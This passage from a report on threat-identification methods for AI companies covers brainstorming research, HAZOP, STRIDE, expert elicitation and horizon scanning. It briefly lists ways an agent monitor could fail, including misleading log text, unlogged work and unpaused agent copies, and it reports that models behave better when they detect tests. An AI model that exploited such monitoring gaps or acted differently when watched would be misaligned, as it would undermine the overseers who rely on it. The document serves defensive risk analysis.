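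A company could cause the same problem by opening a threat modeling session with its existing categories, because participants would probably suggest more threats of the kinds they had just seen. It could instead ask participants to list threats privately first, then show them the categories, which might remind them of something they had missed.

Participants still need to know what a useful entry looks like, so the organizer has to show them an example. If the example is a ransomware attack on a hospital, many of the suggestions may be attacks on hospitals. The organizer could reduce this risk by using an example from an unrelated field, such as a bridge collapse.

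### From traffic and coffee cups to AI threats

Most participants in these experiments were students who spent half an hour or less on questions that any of them could answer. Members of a group knew roughly the same things, so they had little to gain from meeting. Threat modeling often needs people with different knowledge. A biologist may know which step in making a weapon usually defeats amateurs, and an engineer may know that a new model can help with that kind of step, but neither would list the threat alone. Experiments with students who know roughly the same things can't show how often this happens, which is a good reason to follow private listing with a meeting.

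Some evidence from real work favours collaboration. Girotra and colleagues cite a study of patents by Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming, who found that inventors working together produced fewer poor inventions and more very good ones than lone inventors, judged by how often later patents cited each invention. This comparison is less controlled than the laboratory ones, because a team may have put in several times as many hours as a lone inventor.

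The advantage of working separately may also depend on how much people already know. In the 2003 experiment, participants tried to work out a rule as evidence accumulated. Nominal groups lost some of their lead when they brainstormed late, with a lot of evidence to consider. Listing ideas separately might therefore help most with a new kind of capability, and less with a threat such as online fraud, where investigators already have many cases to examine together.

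The stakes are also higher than for students, who hurt nobody when they fail to think of a good product. Specialists who know that a missed threat could kill people may search harder and longer than students do. They may also worry more about looking foolish, or about writing down a danger that a court later finds in the company's files. Diehl and Stroebe's experiment with hidden judges suggests that such worries could deprive a company of many ideas, even when nobody in the room criticizes anything.

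## Which methods find threats that free discussion misses?

Listing threats privately helps people write down more of what they can think of, but it doesn't help with threats that never occur to them. For those, engineers use prompts that take people through a system piece by piece. The prompts seem to help, but researchers who measured the results found that teams still missed many threats, and that two methods used on the same system produced quite different lists.

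### Guide words, what-if questions and fishbones

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from a description of how a system should work. Analysts pair each feature of the system with a guide word such as "no", "more" or "less". Each pair describes a departure from the intended design, and the analysts ask what could cause it and what would follow.

Suppose that an AI company runs hundreds of coding agents and uses another model to monitor them. The monitor reads the agents' activity logs, alerts staff to suspicious actions and can pause an agent. Three guide words and three features already give nine prompts:

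| | No | More | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alerts to staff** | The monitor crashes, and staff take the silence for good behaviour | Staff get so many alerts that they dismiss them unread | The monitor reports only familiar kinds of misbehaviour |
| **Activity it reads** | Agents do some of their work in a system that keeps no log | The logs include text that misleads the monitor | A program shortens the logs and cuts out the important step |
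| **Power to pause agents** | An agent carries on all night because nobody is awake to stop it | The monitor pauses an agent halfway through a repair, and a service goes down | The monitor pauses one agent but not the copies it started |

People who are asked how AI agents might cause harm would probably not mention a crashed monitor first. The method also suits a separate listing stage, because analysts can fill in every cell before judging whether any of these failures is likely.

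HAZOP works here because the monitor has a defined purpose. A general-purpose model has no comparable design to depart from, since its users decide what it is for. Ziosi and colleagues similarly note that such models are hard to assess with methods developed for bounded, predictable systems. A system can also do harm while working as intended, for example if criminals run the same coding agents. Guide words are therefore more useful for examining a particular deployment than for listing everything a new model might do.

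The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is looser and quicker. A facilitator uses broad guide words such as "timing" or "amount" to ask questions like "What if the alert arrives an hour late?" or "What if fifty agents misbehave at once?" The group suggests what could happen and notes any existing safeguards.

To make a fishbone diagram, analysts write a harmful event at the head of the fish, such as "an agent deletes customer records", then work backwards, adding possible causes as the bones. Koessler and Schuett, who reviewed risk assessment techniques for AI companies in 2023, considered this useful when the future is very uncertain. But according to Ziosi and colleagues, Koessler and Schuett also warned that it is poorly suited to non-linear interactions, such as competition. If one company shortens its testing because a rival did, the rival may shorten its own again, and a diagram in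 which every cause points towards the head can't easily show that loop.

### The STRIDE checklist

STRIDE is a method for finding security threats in software, developed at Microsoft. Its name lists six types of threat:

- spoofing, or posing as another user or program
- tampering with data
- repudiation, or denying that one did something
- information disclosure
- denial of service, or making a system unavailable
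- elevation of privilege, or gaining access that one should not have

Analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through the system, then check each part against the threat types that apply to it. For example, they check an outside user for spoofing and repudiation, and a running program for all six types. A catalogue then lists more specific threats to consider under each type.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how well the technique works by having 57 final-year computer science master's students use it over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers, and two security experts marked their reports.

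The average team found 21 correct threats, listed 5 incorrect ones and overlooked 39. The researchers summarized the results with two measures:

precision = correct threats listed / all threats listed

recall = correct threats listed / (correct threats listed + threats overlooked)

Average precision was 0.81, so about four in five of a typical team's entries were right. Average recall was only 0.36, although the researchers had hoped for 0.80. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with more security features. Their precision was 0.76 and their recall 0.31, and they found 0.5 threats per hour.

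Even the low recall figure may overstate how many of the real threats the teams found, because the experts counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in STRIDE's own catalogue, which the students had in front of them. The experts noticed no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. They had the impression that the number of applicable threats had overwhelmed the students.

Teams also varied widely around the average. One team found 53 of the 55 threats it could have found, another found 8 of 60, and half the teams found a quarter or less. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats, but teams that rated the search as harder did, perhaps because they realized how much there was to look for. Most students seemed unaware of how many threats they had missed.

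High precision with low recall is a poor result for a listing stage, where missing a threat is worse than including a wrong one. The study can't show whether STRIDE beats free discussion, because every team used it. It does show that people given a good checklist may not finish it. A company could address this with fairly little effort by dividing the checklist among several people and requiring a written answer for every item, even if the answer is "none found".

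### Looking for important threats first

Some security engineers think that working through everything wastes time, and an experiment with professionals gives them some support. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared two versions of STRIDE at an automotive company. Two teams each had six hours to analyse a system for updating a vehicle's software from a phone. A team of three listed threats with ordinary STRIDE and then ranked them. A team of four, including a trainee, first decided which assets mattered most, then looked only for threats to those.

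| | Listing first | Ranking first |
|---|---|---|
| Threats reported | 27 | 13 |
| Too vague to assess | 15 | 0 |
| Correct, high priority | 4 | 8 |
| Correct, medium priority | 2 | 1 |
| Correct, low priority | 6 | 4 |

The team that began by ranking found twice as many high-priority threats, including all four that the other team found. This counts against the view that listing should always come first. Tuma and colleagues acknowledge that, with only two teams, the difference may come from the people and not the method. The listing team also finished about an hour early, so it could have kept looking.

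The two teams lost threats in different ways. The listing team worked quickly and often wrote entries that were too vague, such as "the phone can be hacked", without saying how. At least one of these entries was a high-priority threat that the ranking team had described properly. The ranking team missed six medium- or low-priority threats that the listing team found. It skipped three because they were outside the parts of the system it had marked as important, and it dismissed the other three as infeasible.

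Ranking first works if people already know what is valuable. Car engineers know that an attacker who controls a vehicle's software is a serious problem, but a company with a new AI model may not know which capabilities matter until it has looked. Still, the experiment suggests that every entry at the listing stage should include a sentence on how the harm would come about.

### Two hazard analyses of one clinic

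In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues compared two whole methods at a London service that gives patients warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group of five staff used SWIFT. Another five, with the same mix of jobs, used healthcare failure modes and effects analysis (HFMEA), in which participants identify how each step of a process could fail and rate every failure for likelihood and severity. Both groups had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

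| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched by the other method | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

More than half the risks on each list had no match on the other. The HFMEA list had 12 risks that were recommended for further analysis and had the highest rating, and the SWIFT list had no full match for any of them. The researchers estimated from the overlap that the service might have about 190 risks in all.

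Each workshop had different participants, which may explain some of the difference. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two groups used the same method on the same process and found only a few risks in common. For a company that wants broad coverage, it may not matter much whether the extra threats come from a second method or a second group, as long as it uses one of them. Few organizations seem to do either. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single method.

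The clinic's records allowed a harder test. The clinic had already investigated several serious incidents, interviewed staff and held regular safety meetings. This work had identified communication with other health services, such as family doctors, as a central problem, but it was largely absent from both new lists. Hygiene and needle safety were also largely absent, even though the clinic takes blood samples.

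This is largely because the diagram of tasks showed only the work that the service controlled, while some of the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. The equivalent in an AI company would be a diagram that covers the company's own product but not what customers build with it.

The HFMEA group also lost a threat that free discussion had found. Someone raised the problem of patients not understanding their treatment, but the group "parked" it because it didn't fit the procedure, and it never reached the final list. Potts and colleagues recommend recording such issues and reviewing them regularly to see whether the scope should change. Without a place to record ideas that don't fit, a guided method will exclude some of the threats people think of.

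Still, four of the five people in the HFMEA workshop, all of whom worked in the service, said it had shown them hazards they hadn't known about.

### Taxonomies and incident databases

A taxonomy sorts known risks into categories, and several now exist for AI. The best known is probably the AI Risk Repository, from researchers at MIT, which combines a review of earlier classifications with a database of risks and its own taxonomy. Others focus on security, such as MITRE's ATLAS, which catalogues the tactics attackers use against AI systems.

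Koessler and Schuett recommend taxonomies because they reduce blind spots and give people a shared picture of the risks. They also warn that taxonomies take a long time to develop and can give a misleading sense of completeness where little data exists. Ziosi and colleagues repeat both warnings.

The second warning is serious, given how readily people in the fault-tree experiments mistook a partial list for a complete one. A taxonomy looks more authoritative than a colleague's sketch, and its neat categories make a missing one hard to notice. Even a careful list depends on decisions about scope. Bengio and colleagues, for example, limited the 2026 edition of their report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The new edition explains the change clearly, but someone who copied only its table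 of contents into a spreadsheet would lose the explanation.

Taxonomies also have the drawback that they organize known risks and do little to help anyone anticipate new ones in a particular use, as Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) note in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*. As with a company's existing categories, people should see a taxonomy only after they have made their own lists. An empty category called "does not fit anywhere" would at least show that the organizers expect the taxonomy to be incomplete.

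Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, list things that have already gone wrong. Real cases are hard to dismiss as far-fetched, and they often include details that nobody would invent. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that many of these databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent the events that get the most attention rather than the most likely or severe ones. Someone who judges AI risks by counting entries could make the same mistake as the people who thought homicide killed more Americans than diabetes.

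A database also can't contain a kind of harm that hasn't happened yet. This matters more for a model with a new capability than for fraud, where new cases tend to resemble old ones. Incident records are still worth consulting. At the clinic, past investigations had found the problems between services that both workshops left out.

### Methods built for AI

Ziosi and colleagues describe aspect-oriented hazard analysis, a method Wisakanto and colleagues proposed in 2025 for the most capable AI systems. It replaces the engineer's diagram of parts with a taxonomy of the system's "aspects". These include its capabilities (what it can do), its domain knowledge (what it knows about a field) and its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do). The categories come from first principles, not past incidents, so in theory the method can identify harms that have never occurred.

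The analysts consider each aspect in the system's context, then trace how it could lead to serious harm. For example, an AI agent that manages a warehouse's stock might negotiate with suppliers by email (a capability), know the prices that rival warehouses pay (domain knowledge), and have permission to place orders (an affordance). None of these looks alarming alone, but an analyst who considers them together might ask whether many such agents could end up fixing prices or buying up a medicine that is running short.

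The method's attention to affordances fills a gap. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and look less systematically at what a deployment lets them do. The same model poses different threats in a chat window than it does with the password to a payment system. But the method still depends on analysts noticing the dangerous combinations, and the number of combinations grows quickly. It needs a test like the one Scandariato and colleagues gave STRIDE, which would count the threats that trained teams overlook.

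In open-ended red-teaming, testers probe the model itself without a fixed list of harms. The other methods described so far rely on people reasoning about what a system might do, whereas a red-teamer can come across something nobody had imagined. Automated red-teaming loses some of this advantage. Zhou and colleagues argue that it relies on threats somebody has already defined, so it finds technical exploits well but often misses harms that emerge from how people use a system.

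Short tests can't reveal a harm that takes months to develop or depends on thousands of users, such as growing reliance on a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues also report a newer problem, that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, testers could spend weeks with it and see nothing wrong.

A surprising result also has to reach the people who keep the list of threats. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had committed to using red-teaming results in its risk models, and all scored 10% or less on this. Outsiders can't easily check what the companies do in practice. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, cite a review which found that non-disclosure agreements generally hide red-teaming practices.

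### AI models as idea generators

AI models can produce a long list of threats in seconds, as often as a company asks, but the lists may be alike. Zhou and colleagues cite several studies in which AI help increased the number of ideas, often while reducing their diversity and originality. They write that when people ask models for AI risks, the models tend to offer familiar ones such as privacy and bias.

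Using several models may not solve this. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in an earlier survey. The newer half of the models also varied less than the older half, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, down from 5.5.

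Kauk also asked each model to choose the most likely cause from four options. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of the answers, competition between developers or countries for 10%, and accidents within organizations for 1%. Malicious use, the main concern in several companies' frameworks, rounded to zero.

The models may well be right that loss of control is the most likely route to extinction. They also chose from a short list, and might have produced more varied threats if Kauk had asked them to write their own. But a company that treated 241 models as independent experts would badly overestimate how many perspectives it had collected. Kauk suggests that the answers probably reflect human writing, including published surveys of experts.

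One way to get more variety is to give a model different roles. Zhou and colleagues began with five stakeholder roles for a companion chatbot, such as its developer and a regulator. The researchers had a model play each role and name others whom the chatbot might affect, then repeated the process with the new roles. The additions included parents, clinical pharmacists and mental health researchers. The simulated people then listed risks and passed them to each other along a network.

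The researchers compared the results with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in workshops. Only 108 of these (44%) matched a risk from any of the model-based methods, so the practitioners thought of many that the methods didn't produce. The comparison is less informative about what the practitioners missed, because only the matched risks received ratings. Even the most "novel" risks in the evaluation had therefore already occurred to a person. One of the most highly rated was unhealthy reliance on the chatbot, which the simulated parent suggested, but researchers had warned about dependence on chatbots in 2021.

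### Whether people or models should go first

Zhou and colleagues also used the risks the models had generated to start a discussion. They recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and put them in 11 teams. Five teams read a report of risks from the practitioners' workshops, and six read one with the same number of risks from the simulated network. Each team then drew a futures wheel, a diagram with a development at the centre, its immediate consequences in the first ring, and their consequences in two outer rings.

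Teams that read the models' risks listed 21.1 risks on average, compared with 15.6 for teams that read the practitioners' list. Both groups averaged 5.2 in the first ring, so the whole difference came from the outer two, which hold the indirect effects that people find hard to imagine. The practitioners' list led to slightly better results on privacy and security. These are small groups, but the result suggests that a varied list from a model can be a better starting point than a conventional list from people. It doesn't show that starting from a list is better than starting with private ideas, because every team read a list.

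Govers and colleagues compared teams with and without AI help in ten workshops with 54 people. For a companion chatbot, teams with AI help listed 48% more benefits, risks and remedies combined. Most of the gain was in benefits and remedies. Teams with help listed 96 risks, and teams without it listed 80. Raters found the AI-assisted risks more plausible and more severe, but no more novel. For a specialized system that allocates donated kidneys, the risk totals were almost equal, at 46 and 42. The researchers also noticed that the risks people thought of themselves were more systemic and long-term, while those from the AI tool mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do.

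They recommend that an AI tool give hints instead of finished ideas at the start, and only when a team is stuck. The tool can do more once the team begins grouping its ideas and removing duplicates.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives a theoretical reason for this order. An engineer who reads an AI-generated hazard list first may adopt its categories, spend most of the available time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard it omits. Managers who see a list appear in minutes may also allow less time for the work. Siddique argues that these four effects multiply. If each left an engineer with 80% of the ability to find further hazards, together they would leave 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

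Siddique's preferred remedies are to have people and the AI system work separately and then merge their lists, or to have people finish a list before asking the system for gaps. Suppose there are 100 threats, of which a team working alone would find 50 and the system would find 40. If the two miss threats independently, the team will also find half of the 60 that the system missed, and the merged list will have 40 + 30 = 70. If reading the system's list first halves the team's success with those 60, the total falls to 40 + 15 = 55, five more than the team would have found alone.

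The theory fits the older experiments on fixation, but Siddique did not test it, and the size of the effect is a guess. The figure of 70 is also optimistic, because a model trained on published safety frameworks may miss the same threats as people who have read them. In the worst case, the model finds only threats already among the team's 50.

Accuracy is a smaller problem. Siddique cites a test in which only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that four models generated for HAZOP were valid, and another in which experts had to correct about half of ChatGPT-4's suggestions for a different hazard analysis. Newer models probably make fewer errors, and some are acceptable at the listing stage. Participants in Govers and colleagues' workshops admitted they were less critical of the tool's ideas when time was short. That would be dangerous in a final decision, but it does little harm if somebody checks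 the entries before the company acts on them.

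## How should experts be consulted?

A company that uses guide words or checklists still needs people who know the subject, and it often has to look for them outside. It can ask these experts to suggest threats, or to estimate how likely and how severe the listed threats are. It should treat an unusual answer differently in each case. If only one of 38 experts mentions a particular threat, the company should keep it, because finding such threats is the reason for asking so many people. If 37 experts put the chance of an attack near 5% and one says 60%, the company should ask that expert why, but it has little reason to plan around 60%. A method that draws experts towards agreement can therefore improve their estimates but leave unusual threats off the list.

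### Delphi, the nominal group technique and IDEA

In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again, often for three rounds. They never have to meet, and nobody knows which answer came from the most famous panelist. An organizer can use the first round to collect threats, but the later rounds are for revising estimates.

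The nominal group technique brings people together but restricts when they talk. Participants write down ideas in silence, read them out in turn, discuss them and then rank them privately. The Decision Lab's *Guiding Effective Group Decision-Making Strategies* recommends it for collecting independent contributions and giving everyone time to speak. Of the three methods, it suits the listing stage best, because silent writing avoids production blocking. The brainstorming experiments support silent writing, but they don't show whether the final ranking picks the right ideas.

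The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is designed mainly for estimates. Experts investigate a question, answer it privately, discuss their reasoning, and then answer again privately. The organizer combines the second answers with a formula, so the group does not have to agree.

For a numerical question, each expert usually gives a lowest, a best and a highest value. The standard formula averages each of these across the experts. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* also describes an alternative that turns each expert's answers into a probability distribution and mixes the distributions. According to the primer, the evidence on which method works better is mixed.

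The choice between averaging experts' estimates and combining them in a mixture can matter for an unfamiliar threat. Suppose one expert thinks 1% to 3% of amateurs could carry out a certain attack with a model's help, and another thinks 20% to 40% could. Averaging gives a range of 10.5% to 21.5%, which neither believes. A mixture keeps both possibilities, so the company can see that its experts disagree about something basic.

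Studies of accuracy are fairly encouraging. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which structured methods such as Delphi and IDEA improved group judgement and outperformed prediction markets. It also cites a review of a long-term Delphi study in health care, whose predictions were accurate on 14 of 18 issues. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by developers of IDEA, reports that the protocol has helped people predict which research findings will replicate.

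Delphi's record is hard to judge because organizers apply the method inconsistently, and critics say it creates unjustified confidence in subjective opinions. Replication is also an easier test, because researchers can repeat an experiment and see who was right, whereas nobody can rerun the next five years of AI development. These results all concern predictions, so they don't show whether any of the methods produces a more complete list of threats.

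### How a horizon scan works

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for emerging threats and opportunities. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at the University of Cambridge, has run a scan with colleagues every year since 2009. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 26 people scored 96 issues, discussed the top 35 and chose 15.

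Sutherland also led the discussions for Kemp and colleagues' bioengineering scan, which shows clearly how listing and ranking can follow each other:

1. **Submission.** The organizers asked 38 participants for two to five issues each. After merging duplicates, they had 83.
2. **Scoring.** Participants had about three weeks to score every issue from 0 to 1,000, anonymously, for a combination of plausibility, novelty and impact. They also noted whether they had heard of it before.
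3. **Shortlisting.** The organizers adjusted for generous and harsh scorers, then kept the top 41 issues.
4. **Research.** At least two participants acted as "cynics" for each issue and read up on it.
5. **Discussion.** Twenty-five of the participants met in Cambridge and spent about ten minutes on each issue. The person who had proposed it could not speak until at least three others had.
6. **Rescoring.** Participants scored each issue again, anonymously, after discussing it. The top 20 made the final list.

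The adjustment in the third step converts each score into a z-score:

z = (score − participant's average score) / standard deviation of that participant's scores

If two experts' scores vary equally, a 700 from one who usually gives 400 counts for more than a 700 from one who usually gives 650.

The second round of scoring changed the result a lot. Eleven of the final 20 issues had been outside the top 20 in the first round, and so had four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues think discussion changed people's minds. Some of the change may have happened because 13 participants couldn't attend, and a changed ranking isn't necessarily a better one. But if issues can move that far, some of the roughly 40 left off the shortlist before any discussion might also have reached the final list.

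The listing stage also involved some judgement, because the organizers asked for issues that were "novel, plausible and high-impact". Someone with a strange idea might have held it back. To counter this, the organizers secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates and propose more speculative issues. Of the nine issues they proposed, six reached the shortlist and four reached the final list, compared with about two expected at the average success rate. Two people are too few to prove much, but ideas that participants might otherwise have kept to themselves did well once others had examined them.

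A company can't copy the scoring from horizon scans unchanged, because it rewards novelty and marks down well-known dangers. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, well-known issues received the lowest possible score, however serious they were. A similar scan of AI threats would probably leave out ordinary phishing, so it would be better for finding gaps in a company's list than for replacing it.

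The entries also need to be about equally specific. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, the 2017 predecessor of the bioengineering scan, explains that a broad issue usually outscores a narrow one because it includes many narrower issues. "Misuse of AI agents" would probably score higher than "purchasing agents that buy up a scarce medicine", though only the second is specific enough for a tester to know what to look for.

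### Whether the chosen topics later mattered

*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the 15 topics from the 2009 conservation scan, using scientific literature and news reports. Five topics seemed to have had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. Kemp and colleagues say the scans identified microplastic pollution and synthetic meat about six years before the public took notice.

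In the STRIDE study's terms, 11 out of 15 measures precision. To measure recall, the reviewers would have needed a separate list of the conservation issues that became important by 2019. They would also have needed to follow the issues the panel rejected, because if 11 of every 15 of those had mattered too, the ranking would have added nothing. Future reviewers of the bioengineering scan can compare selected and rejected issues, because Kemp and colleagues published the anonymous scores for the whole list. AI companies could allow the same check by publishing the threats they reject.

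The 2017 bioengineering scan shows that a panel can choose the right topic but get the date wrong. It listed vaccine platforms that developers could adapt to a new pandemic, but put them in the group expected to matter most after more than ten years. Three years later, companies were testing COVID-19 vaccines built on such platforms. An AI company that puts off testing for a threat because experts don't expect the threat soon could make the same mistake with worse consequences.

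A high ranking doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it, either. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* identified questions, many about freshwater ecosystems, that people considered highly relevant but that relatively few reviews had addressed over the decade. Perhaps for such reasons, the organizers of the conservation scans no longer present prediction as their main value, according to Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025).

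### Why experts should write before they talk

Experts are useful because they know different things, but discussion tends to return to what everyone knows. Stasser and Titus (1985) demonstrated this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight strengths and four weaknesses, and each of the others had four of each. (The remaining facts were neutral.)

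In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read about all four of A's weaknesses but only two of A's strengths, a different two for each person. Between them, the members of each of these groups had enough information to see that A was best. The researchers also varied whether the partial information favoured B for everyone, or B for half the group and C for the other half.

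| What members had read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial information favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial information favouring B or C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Discussion should have helped the groups with partial information most, but their support for A fell slightly. Everyone knew that other members might have different facts. The seven groups that did choose A each happened to include at least two people who preferred it from the start.

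Part of the explanation is simple probability. Suppose that each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to only one member then has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact known to all four has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴ = 76%

People also tend to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer, which makes the imbalance worse.

Later research has confirmed the problem. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies, in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different information than when they shared all of it. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups that were paid to choose well still picked an inferior option most of the time. Longer meetings may not help either. The British Psychological Society summarizes another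 meta-analysis, covering 4,795 groups, in which groups that talked more tended to share less of what only some members knew.

These groups were choosing between options, while a group at the listing stage only has to collect them. But in both cases, the more people know about something, the more likely someone is to mention it. Most AI safety specialists have read about biological weapons and cyberattacks, so those threats will come up. If only one person in the group has worked in hospital purchasing, she may never mention a threat that only she would recognize.

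If experts have to submit their threats in writing beforehand, those threats reach the list whether or not the experts speak. The bioengineering scan then set aside ten minutes for each shortlisted issue so that familiar subjects couldn't take up the whole day. Even a little preparation may help. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* reports that people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know.

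### Who should be on the panel

Private submission can only produce threats that someone on the panel would think of. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that their final list reflects the people who took part. Their 2017 panel had 27 members, all from the United Kingdom and the United States. For the 2020 scan, they recruited 38 people from six continents, half of them new, with a higher proportion of social scientists. The 2020 list differed substantially from the 2017 one.

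The organizers had also widened their definition of bioengineering, but they say this explains only two of the 20 issues. The rest of the difference could come from the new members, the improved method or three years of new research. Separating these causes would require sending the same request to two different panels at the same time. The scan therefore suggests but doesn't establish that diverse panels produce different lists, and it doesn't show that the new list was better.

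For estimates, there is a clear mathematical reason to want variety. If each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ, the average of n experts has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten experts cuts the variance to 55% of a single expert's, and averaging 100 cuts it only to 50.5%. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging ten experts cuts it to 28%. A small panel from different backgrounds can therefore be more accurate than a much larger one whose members have read the same papers, provided that the individual experts are equally accurate.

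Experts from established fields will tend to list the threats those fields already recognize. *Trouble on the horizon* argues that many studies of invasive species misuse the term "horizon scanning" because they try to predict which species will arrive next, instead of looking for changes in trade, technology or climate that could create new kinds of invasion. In the European exercise described in *Developing a list of invasive alien species likely to threaten biodiversity*, experts independently listed species, scored them, then met to agree on a ranking, which reduced 329 candidates to 66. The procedure was good, but every entry was a species, so the list had no place for a new route by which many species might spread. If a company asks virologists and network security specialists for AI threats, it will probably get thorough lists of biological threats and cyberattacks.

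Recruitment can narrow a panel too. Six experts chose the participants for the bioengineering scan, and people usually invite those they know or have read. The panel under-represented industry, communities and policymakers. By the time of the workshop, it had also lost its members from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia.

An easy remedy is to collect ideas from more people than will attend. The 20 core members of the 2014 conservation panel drew on at least 369 contributors, including about 150 reached through the expert commissions of an international conservation body. An AI company could ask its panellists to consult teachers, nurses, fraud investigators and customers before submitting their lists.

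Automated internet searches can widen the list further, but someone has to choose the search terms. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* notes that experts can describe new issues that don't have keywords yet, and can draw on information that isn't online.

### How experts ranked AI risks in 2025

In a recent large study, experts ranked AI risks from a list that others had written. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

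The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and organizations take no additional measures. The last column compares them with the tracked categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval | Tracked by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | Partly |
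| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | Partly |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | No |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | No |

Three of the five are outside OpenAI's tracked categories, which shows that a longer list can direct experts' attention to harms that a list of testable capabilities leaves out. OpenAI didn't necessarily choose badly, because competition between developers isn't a model capability and no test of a model could measure it.

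The order within the top five means little, since the average scores differ by only 0.05. It also depends on what experts assume. When they assumed that governments and companies would take practical, affordable precautions, their estimated chance of catastrophe from competition fell to 7%, below environmental harm at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%.

The ranking also depended on how the researchers asked the question. All participants also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they had expertise in them. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth on this measure but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed risks outside their fields more, or worried about something the severity scale didn't capture.

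The probabilities are experts' beliefs and may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than other experts. They also gave estimates only in areas they knew, where they might be especially concerned. Of the 826 experts the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey. Among all participants, 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

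The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about blind spots. Participants scored 24 risks from the MIT repository's taxonomy, and the published method describes no step for adding others. The researchers chose the taxonomy because it was the most comprehensive available. It combines 74 earlier frameworks, so it is much broader than any company's list, but like any taxonomy it covers only known risks. Unlike the car fault tree, it had no category for other problems.

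Some categories were also so broad that a company could accept the ranking and still not know what to test for. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, ranges from a state's autonomous weapons programme to a lone person misusing an ordinary AI tool.

One risk on the list, harm to AI systems themselves (if they can be harmed), was hard to rank because the severity scale had no category for it. The scale covered harms such as deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy. Experts struggled to adapt it and gave the risk low ratings. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of the main figures and warned readers not to take them as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. A new kind of threat could get similarly low ratings on a scale that a company had designed for familiar ones.

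Before showing anyone the taxonomy, the researchers could easily have asked each expert an open question about which AI risks worried them, then counted how many answers fitted none of the 24 categories.

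## How can a long list be ranked without losing unfamiliar threats?

The earlier arithmetic showed that a longer list of threats helps only if people choose well from it. They may not. In experiments on choosing ideas, people who produced many more good ideas did not choose better ones.

### Choosing the best ideas

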